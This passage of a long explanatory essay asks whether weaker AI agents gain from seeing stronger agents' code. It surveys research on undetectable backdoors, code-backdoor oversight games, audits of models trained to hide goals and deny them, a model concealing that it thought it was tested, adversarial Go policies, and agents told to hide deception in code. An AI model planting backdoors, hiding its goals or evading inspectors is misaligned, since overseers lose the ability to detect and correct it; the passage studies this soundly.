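A more capable agent might not be able to check the code's behaviour either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

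They prove two results about what the bank can find out:

- If the bank can only send the model inputs and look at its answers, it can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds for any model, provided that one-way functions exist.
- For some simple networks, the bank can't tell an altered model from an honest one even if it has all the weights and the training data. This depends on stronger assumptions. For one type of network, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) must be hard, as some modern cryptography also assumes. For another, it must be hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of points hidden in a random network.

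Both results apply to every efficient inspector (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size), including inspectors far more capable than the company that trained the model. In principle, a weaker agent could therefore hide a behaviour from a stronger one. If it could do so at will, both agents could deviate without being detected, and the gains in the last two rows of the table would disappear.

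The second result covers only networks with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn features, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Developers usually train a network's layers much further, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive that training. The theorem is also about models that sort inputs into two classes, which are very different from an agent that bargains. The theorem shows that somebody could plant such a backdoor, but not that ordinary models contain one.

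The bank may also be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. It could demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the company didn't choose. This would be expensive, and a stronger agent is unlikely to let a weaker one dictate its training. The bank could also average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each application, so that a tiny change can't flip the result, but it would need to know roughly how large the company's changes could be.

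A more common way to plant a backdoor is to add examples of the unwanted behaviour to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give the attacker the same advantage if the rule for triggering the backdoor enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model the rule, an inspector with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

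This helps a weaker agent only to a limited extent. The agent would need enough computing power to repeat the attacker's training, as well as examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which are hard to get before something has gone wrong.

### Code inspection across a measured gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models of different ability find backdoors in ordinary code. One model, the attacker, adds a backdoor to a short Python program. The attacker wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker picks, and gets past a second model that inspects the code. The researchers remove all comments before the inspection.

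Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one they lose. Engels and colleagues then used the results of the backdoor games to rate each model separately as an attacker and as an inspector, and fitted lines to show how these two ratings rise with general ability.

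The attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the inspectors' rose only slightly. Engels and colleagues estimate from the fitted lines that oversight would succeed 10 per cent of the time when the attacker's general rating is 400 points higher than the inspector's, and less often as the gap grows.

The 10 per cent figure is a projection that assumes the lines continue without levelling off. It also assumes a chain of inspectors if that works better than a single inspection. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. In the actual games, the inspectors did much better, and even the strongest attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest inspectors.

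Better attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector. So the steep line mostly reflects coding skill and is weak evidence that stronger models hide things better. However, the test was fairly easy for the inspectors because the backdoors were in short programs and often obvious to humans. A real backdoor could be spread over many files. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones.

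### When a weak reviewer has a reliable check

More recent work suggests that a reader's ability can matter less than the information it has. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked six older or smaller models to review code changes written by GPT-5.4. Each change was meant to fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and most of the faulty ones left out something the fix required. In one case, the new code was supposed to reject any value other than true or false, but it still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

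The reviewers did badly when they saw only the change. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, accepted all nine incomplete fixes in one set. Guo and colleagues then compared two kinds of help on 122 other changes, 90 of them faulty. The first was a set of organised but unchecked notes on what might be missing. The second combined those notes with the results of the project's official tests.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught, notes only | Good changes rejected, notes only | Faulty changes caught, with test results | Good changes rejected, with test results |
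|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given the test results, the smallest reviewer did better than two much larger ones. But the official tests also defined which changes counted as faulty, so the reviewers had in effect been given the answer. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with automatic checks and tests written by a language model, their system caught 76 per cent of the faulty changes but also rejected 66 per cent of the good ones. Of the changes that failed one of these tests, 82 per cent were faulty, but only 30 per cent of those that passed were good.

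These were honest mistakes. A stronger agent that wanted to hide something would make sure its code passed the tests, as the attackers in the backdoor game had to. A failed test is therefore a good reason for a weaker agent to refuse a deal, but a pass does not prove that the code is safe.

Another option is to make the code easier to read. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) proposes requiring a strong model to write code in a restricted form that explicitly states the type of every piece of data and the rules each part must obey. A weak reviewer can then check those rules one at a time instead of trying to understand the whole program. A small backdoor experiment gave encouraging results, but restricting how a model writes code doesn't make the model itself easier to read.

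### Looking inside the network

An agent that receives another's full code can also study the activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They trained 56 versions of an open model to have a hidden behaviour, such as loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

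When Haiku could only chat with the models, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using another model to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read or altered the activations helped less. They raised the average from 40 to 47 per cent on a group of relatively easy models and made almost no difference on a harder group.

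Haiku was probably more capable than the suspect, so the experiment didn't test a weaker agent inspecting a stronger one. But access to the internals was less useful than a better way to ask questions. If this holds more generally, a weaker agent might get most of the benefit of disclosure just by questioning the stronger agent's model freely.

Some newer tools use the inspected model's own abilities to interpret it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A closer reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the activation. These descriptions helped AI investigators find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. They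 also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which is what Alice would have needed to know about Bobble's AI.

A weaker agent could benefit greatly from such a translator, but it would have to train and run copies of a model larger than itself. It also couldn't fully trust the descriptions, because they sometimes include invented details, such as a king the text never mentioned. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines a related tool, also a retrained copy of the inspected model, and finds that it can miss particular concepts.

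Reading a model's internals may become more important as models improve. Anthropic's researchers worry that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about what more capable models are doing (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A weaker agent that relied on a stronger agent's written reasoning could therefore miss the reasoning that determined whether the stronger agent would cooperate.

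## A weak Go program that beat a much stronger one

A weaker agent may be unable to predict what a program will do by reading its code, but it can still run the program many times and look for situations where the program fails. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans, but it was otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the second program. When the team let the public play it online for a month, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

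### How the attacker learned to win

The researchers didn't let the attacker use KataGo's weights, the numbers its neural network had learned in training. The attacker could only submit board positions and receive the network's ratings of possible moves and its estimate of which side would win. KataGo stayed the same throughout each match.

KataGo chooses a move by using its network to explore how the game might continue. Its search setting is the number of visits per move, roughly how many positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, it outplays all humans.

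The attacker trained by playing about a million games against KataGo. Before each move it examined possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first matched it against early versions from KataGo's published training history. As it improved, they moved it on to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

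| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo lost because its network misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. The program typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A human with a few months' experience might have seen the danger.

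### Prediction without understanding

The attacker found this weakness by trial and error, and the researchers worked out afterwards what it was. They then compared the network's internal activity on boards with and without a ring. A few groups of numbers in one layer changed sharply when a ring was present, but this didn't show where the error began.

KataGo was much better at Go, but the attacker was better at predicting its opponent. KataGo's search models its opponent as playing like KataGo, which was badly wrong here, whereas the attacker could query KataGo to find out what it would play. Although the attacker had not analysed anything, it was therefore the stronger agent in the sense that matters for exchanging code.

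The attacker's predictions didn't need to be exact either. Even when KataGo examined millions of positions per move, the attacker predicted its replies using only the network's initial output, without search, which reduced the computation needed. These inexact predictions sometimes led to mistakes. A Go expert found that in five of its nine losses at a million visits, the attacker had reached a winning position and then blundered. A more faithful simulation of KataGo's search corrected all five blunders, in two cases with only ten simulated visits per reply.

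KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself in training, and the weakness remained. In self-play, a program plays an opponent with the same habits and weaknesses, so the games may rarely reach the positions that would expose those weaknesses. The attacker needed less than a fiftieth as many games because it was trained to find any way to beat this particular opponent.

Once somebody has found a weakness, others may be able to use it without access to the program. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way unaided. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat a different program, Leela Zero. A stronger agent that keeps its code secret may therefore still be vulnerable if a similar program is public.

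### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version using a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

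Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained a new attacker against each finished program.

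| Program attacked | Visits per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| With practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| With practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| With practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
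| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had put the original attacker's training compute at 14 per cent of KataGo's, but the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The attack on the transformer is less impressive, because the researchers had trained that program only briefly and with less compute than the attacker used. But it shows that the older network design isn't the only cause of the vulnerability.

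The repairs made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker trained with 5 per cent of KataGo's compute won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The rise in attackers' win rates from May 2023 to May 2024 doesn't show that the repairs weakened KataGo, because the attackers differed and the researchers stopped training the first one early to meet a deadline.

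Training against the December 2023 version also revealed a second, unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The attacker that used it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

In 2026, after these tests, KataGo released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes them as significantly stronger and less prone to misreading complicated fights. The published attacks are older than these networks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

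In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, a former champion who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, said that people can still beat the best programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be hopeless, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He didn't present a test of any particular version, so his claim is weaker evidence than the experiments.

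In ordinary play, even the best humans need a head start against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, faced it in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He went on to win the series, which PC Gamer reported was the first time a human had done so against an advanced engine (*Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*).

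### How many trial runs a weaker agent needs

The original attack took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single graphics processor of the type the researchers used as their reference. It also needed people who knew how to set up the training. A weaker agent could probably copy the published method, but it might not have the computing power.

An attacker trained with about half as much compute still won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with a third as much won 65 per cent. Another attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, took even less compute (20 GPU-days). It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule stopped it.

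Trying situations at random would be much less efficient. If a program fails in one situation in 100,000, a thousand random trials have a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure, and it takes about 300,000 to reach 95 per cent. The attacker did better by building on partial successes, first against weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. Publishing a stronger agent's earlier versions makes this kind of search easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations where an agent plays badly and does not train an opponent.

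If the weaker agent has to send its queries to the stronger agent's server, the stronger agent can count and limit them. A weaker agent that has the weights can run the program in private as often as its computing power allows. It can also skip the search for flaws and use the program itself. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker with KataGo's weights could win half its games against KataGo without any training, by using a copy of KataGo to choose its moves.

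The same could happen in a negotiation. A weaker agent that received a stronger agent's full model could have a copy bargain on its behalf, perhaps just by giving it new instructions. Full disclosure might therefore remove most of the capability gap, if the weaker agent has the resources to run the copy. The weaker agent would also have to trust the copy to act in its interest, which is hard to check if the model might contain a backdoor.

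### If the stronger agent can change its program

A flaw is easy to repair once the stronger agent has seen it used. KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 version to the program's training. By May 2024 the attack on rings won 3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65 per cent, and the other attack won none at 512 visits, down from 91 per cent. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

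But the repairs stopped particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 version by training an attacker from a year earlier for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo by then. So a weaker agent may keep finding ways to win if it can test each new version. If it can test only one version, later repairs may block the attack it found.

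Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could defend itself by updating while an attacker is still learning how to beat it. A stronger agent that wants to be trusted can't easily do this, because the weaker agent has to rely on the program it was shown. But if the stronger agent promises not to change its program, any flaw remains until the deal is done.

### What one flaw is worth in a bargain

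In Go, one bad enough mistake can lose the game, but a flaw in a bargaining agent helps the other side only if that side can trigger it through its own offers or messages and benefit from the result. For instance, a flaw that made the agent reject every offer ending in a seven would help nobody.

The weaker agent also has to compare exploiting the flaw with dealing honestly. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it could cooperate for a payoff of 2, or try a trick that makes the stronger agent cooperate while it defects. The weaker agent gets 3 if the trick works and 1 if it fails, because both agents then defect. The trick is therefore worth trying only if it works more than half the time. The best attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A trick that reliable would get the agent 2.12 on average, hardly more than cooperating, and would probably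 end any future dealings.

KataGo also had no access to the attacker's code. If both agents disclose their code, the stronger one can run the two programs against each other, see that its own loses, and either repair it or refuse to deal. An attack therefore does little for a weaker agent that has to disclose it before the stronger agent's program is final.

Trial runs may be more useful for deciding whether to deal at all. As with the tests of code changes, a failure is a good reason to refuse. But passing proves little, since the first repaired KataGo won all 400 of those games against the original attacker and still had the weakness.

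A weaker agent that finds a flaw in a stronger one could also offer to sell the information, since the stronger agent might pay a lot to learn of the flaw before somebody else exploits it. But the weaker agent would have to prove that the flaw exists, and a demonstration may reveal what it is. The Go expert learned the whole attack from records of games, so a buyer might learn enough from one demonstration to repair the flaw without paying.

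## Language models of unequal strength, with and without sight of each other's code

Stronger agents may get better deals even when no agent discloses its code. Two studies of bargaining between language models show how much worse weaker agents do in that case, which gives a baseline for judging what disclosure adds.

### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which AI agents traded the belongings of company employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting the employee it represented.

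The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. They exchanged goods only according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four markets and estimates that sellers got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are roughly 13 and 12 per cent. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

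The company assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price difference reflects that as well as its haggling, though the owner benefits from both.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for those higher asking prices, the difference was around $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less. A trial this small could miss a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that tough instructions can make up for a weaker model.

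The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could be due to chance.

This is understandable, because an owner who gets $38 for a bike never learns that a better agent would have got $65. An owner whose agent loses money by disclosing its code might not notice the loss either.

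### What the weaker side loses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Both sides knew the list price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To measure the effect of a capability gap, they paired DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, with three weaker models and compared the results with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

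| Buyer | Seller | Discount from list price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
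| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, probably in part because of the list price. Two strong agents settle only 6 per cent below it, so a weak buyer can't do much worse unless it pays more than the list price. A weak seller's price can fall further. The seller's profit also falls by a larger percentage than the price, because its costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

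Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Since these models come from the same family, the difference probably reflects ability more than differences in how developers train their models.

The weakest models sometimes broke their owners' limits. As a buyer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went over its budget 11.8 per cent of the time, and as a seller it accepted less than the wholesale cost 7.9 per cent of the time. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent.

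Several models also paid more than the list price when they had a large budget. Often, the seller first asked how much the buyer could spend. The buyer revealed its budget, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. An agent that reveals its limit when asked has less to gain from keeping its code secret.

### Predicting what a program will do

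To benefit from another agent's code, a model has to predict what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines. They asked twelve models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

The researchers also checked whether the models relied on descriptive names. In a "masked" version of the code, they deleted the comments and replaced the name of each strategy with a meaningless one. In an "obfuscated" version, they scrambled the names of all functions and variables too. Both versions kept the original logic. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the models when they reasoned before answering.

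| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that obfuscation had only a minor effect on average. But it hurt the weaker models more, with GPT-4.1 losing about 1 percentage point, GPT-4.1 Nano 13, and the small Qwen model nearly 10. A stronger agent could therefore widen the capability gap just by renaming its variables.

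Mistral Small was right about only 40 per cent of the original programs when it had to answer at once, which is worse than a coin toss. Reasoning first raised its accuracy to 80 per cent, which left it not far behind the best models. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Differences of this size can decide whether a deal goes ahead. In Bobble's trust game, Alice gains $25,000 by trusting an AI that cooperates and loses $100,000 by trusting one that defects. Suppose half of the AIs she meets would cooperate, and she misjudges both kinds equally often. If she trusts only those she judges to be cooperative, she makes money on average only if she is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

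If Alice were as accurate as GPT-4.1 Nano, she would gain about $2,750 on average from each AI she trusted after reading its original code. With obfuscated code she would lose about $13,900, so she would do better to walk out. If she were as accurate as o4-mini, she would still gain about $5,250 with obfuscated code. An honest stronger agent that wants to do business with a weak reader therefore has a reason to write clear code.

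The test was easier than a real exchange of code. The programs came from a public library, so the models may have seen them in training. The programs were also short, contained no neural networks, and were not written to mislead a reader. The backdoor games between attackers and inspectors came closer to the problem of misleading code.

### Programs written by equals

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open Chinese language model, write all the programs for matches between two agents. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the agents submitted programs that played ten rounds against each other. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the one its opponent had just used. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

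The agents differed only in their instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some were free to deceive. The researchers reminded the last group that the opponent would see their code and told them to keep any sign of deception out of it.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

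GPT-4o classified the resulting programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics and sometimes copied their opponents' logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the other agents did, and only they regularly used feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. One deceptive program in the Coin Game simulated its opponent's likely reply to each possible move before choosing one.

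The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. Every type of agent scored highest against cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the other types.

The programs examined their opponents' current code most in the first stage and much less after that. Even so, GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 per cent of the later programs were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents still responded to each other, but they did so while writing their programs instead of having the programs examine the opponent's code.

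In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code became simpler over time as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the Coin Game, the code became more complicated.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

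The same model wrote both sides' programs, so these results don't show how a weaker agent would fare. A trick that fails against an equally capable agent might well fool a weaker one.

### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with ordinary prose. One player, the dictator, decides alone whether to split an endowment of 60 equally or keep it all. Scores rise with the logarithm of the amount each player receives, so an equal split earns each player 3.43 points, while keeping everything earns the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing.

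Each player's strategy is a short text, and the dictator's decision can depend on what the recipient's text says. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out what the dictator's strategy implied. Nine strategies played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves. These five include the top three and the bottom two:

| Strategy | Rule | Shared with it (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
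| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with you | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not overly generous ones | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 7 | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always keep everything | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish came last in the Glass tournament, where strategies were visible, because only Generous shared with it. Glass didn't run the tournament with strategies hidden, but selfish strategies should do best in that case. A dictator that couldn't read the recipient's strategy would earn 0.68 more by keeping everything, and nobody could punish it for that later.

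Reciprocity wasn't enough to make every pair cooperate. Cooperation coalition didn't share with Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry punished Cooperation coalition for that by not sharing with it.

The results didn't depend much on which model read the strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with Opus on at least 96 per cent of the 81 decisions. But all three were capable readers. The rules also sometimes left the answer open. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, for example, its text is consistent with both sharing and refusing. Opus chose sharing, which Glass defends as what the author of such a strategy probably intended. Two DupocBots, by contrast, cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

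A weaker or more suspicious reader might decide differently. A strategy loses 3.43 points each time others wrongly refuse to share with it, but only 0.68 each time it wrongly shares with somebody else. An agent that discloses its strategy in prose therefore has a strong reason to describe it clearly.

Prose can also manipulate the model that reads it. A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an earlier call for entries, expected entrants to compete at writing text that makes the reading model favour its author, regardless of the other strategy. According to a reply, people review the entries and reject clear attempts to do this. A weaker agent that reads a stronger one's instructions during a negotiation would have no such reviewers.

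Glass motivates the game with a meeting between two civilisations, one far more advanced and able to read the other's intentions. In the tournament, however, each strategy plays dictator and recipient equally often, and the same model does the reading for all of them.

The result depends heavily on the players taking turns as dictator. If the others share with a strategy only when it shares with them, it loses 0.68 by sharing each time it is the dictator and gains 3.43 each time it is the recipient. Sharing therefore leaves it better off only if it is the recipient in more than about one round in six. An agent so strong that it is nearly always the dictator would do better to keep everything.

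### Unequal models that can see each other's code

At least one experiment, the *CodeClash* benchmark (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), varies both the strength of the models and their access to each other's code. Language models write programs that compete in games and revise them after each round. Normally, neither side sees the other's code, but in one variation, three models each received a copy of the program their opponent had used in the previous round.

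| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Rounds in which it looked at the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | 52.9% |

The strongest model gained and the weakest lost, as one would expect if the better reader benefits more when both sides can see each other's code. But GPT-5 gained the most while looking at its opponents' code the least, so it isn't clear that reading the code caused these changes.

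Chance may also have affected the difference between the two conditions. Each model played 300 rounds with visible code. Even if the rounds were independent, luck could easily shift the difference by 3 or 4 percentage points. Rounds within a tournament aren't independent, so the shift could be larger.

Yang and colleagues name Core War in the main text but Halite in the appendix, so it isn't certain which game the models played. The win rates fit Halite better, since GPT-5 ranked well below Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Core War.

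*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) studied disclosure in one direction only. Five models of varying ability each wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent, which couldn't read anything or adapt. The models could revise their programs over five rounds. Each model did this both with the rules of the game alone and with the rules plus the opponent's source code.

All five models won more often with the source code. This advantage shrank towards zero for GPT-5 over the five rounds because it learned to win without the code. Weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast kept the advantage because they hardly improved when they had only the rules and the results.

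Rahmani and colleagues also found that seeing the code tended to help each model more against opponents it had done badly against without the code. This is weaker evidence because they calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without the code from the win rate with it, so bad luck in the games without the code would make the gain look larger.

The main experiment tested how much a model can learn about a program without seeing its code. The model watched a hidden program play and could design opponents to test it, then tried to write a program that behaved the same way. GPT-5's programs closed 72 per cent of the gap in behaviour between a simple starter program and the hidden one, while those of gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model, closed 34 per cent.

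Keeping code secret may protect an agent least against strong models, which it has most reason to fear. A strong model that can watch the agent often enough will work out much of its behaviour without seeing the code.

*RevengeBench* and *CodeClash* seem to disagree about who benefits from visible code. One explanation is that a weaker model gains from reading its opponent's code, but loses that gain when the opponent can also read its code. This matches the theory of the trust games, where a weaker agent could lose the benefit of reading the stronger agent's code by showing its own. But this is only a guess, because the two studies had only one model, GPT-5, in common and used mostly different games.

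Both studies also measured contests that one side wins and the other loses. None of the studies compared here covers unequal models that can see each other's code and both gain from a deal:

| Study | Models of unequal strength | Visible code or strategies | Both sides can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, repeated play | No | Yes | Yes |
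| Glass | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Yes | One side only | No |

The effect of disclosure on a bargain between unequal language models therefore still has to be inferred from theory and these partial tests. A market like Project Deal could test it directly by letting some agents read others' instructions. Project Deal's instructions drew on interviews about prices, so a Haiku seller would probably lose money by showing them to an Opus buyer. But if the seller could also take the money and keep the goods, the buyer might refuse to pay without seeing the code that controls delivery.

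## Terms on which a weaker agent could disclose

A weaker agent can refuse when its counterpart asks to see its code. At worst the counterpart leaves, and the weaker agent gets what it would have had without a deal. When Bob refused in the joint project, he lost nothing he could have kept, because Alice would have robbed him. Bobble would have given up $25,000 by refusing, because Alice wouldn't have trusted it with her savings. Any other terms have to leave the weaker agent better off than refusing would.

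### What silence gives away

The other side can also learn something from a refusal to disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981, and it is now called unravelling.

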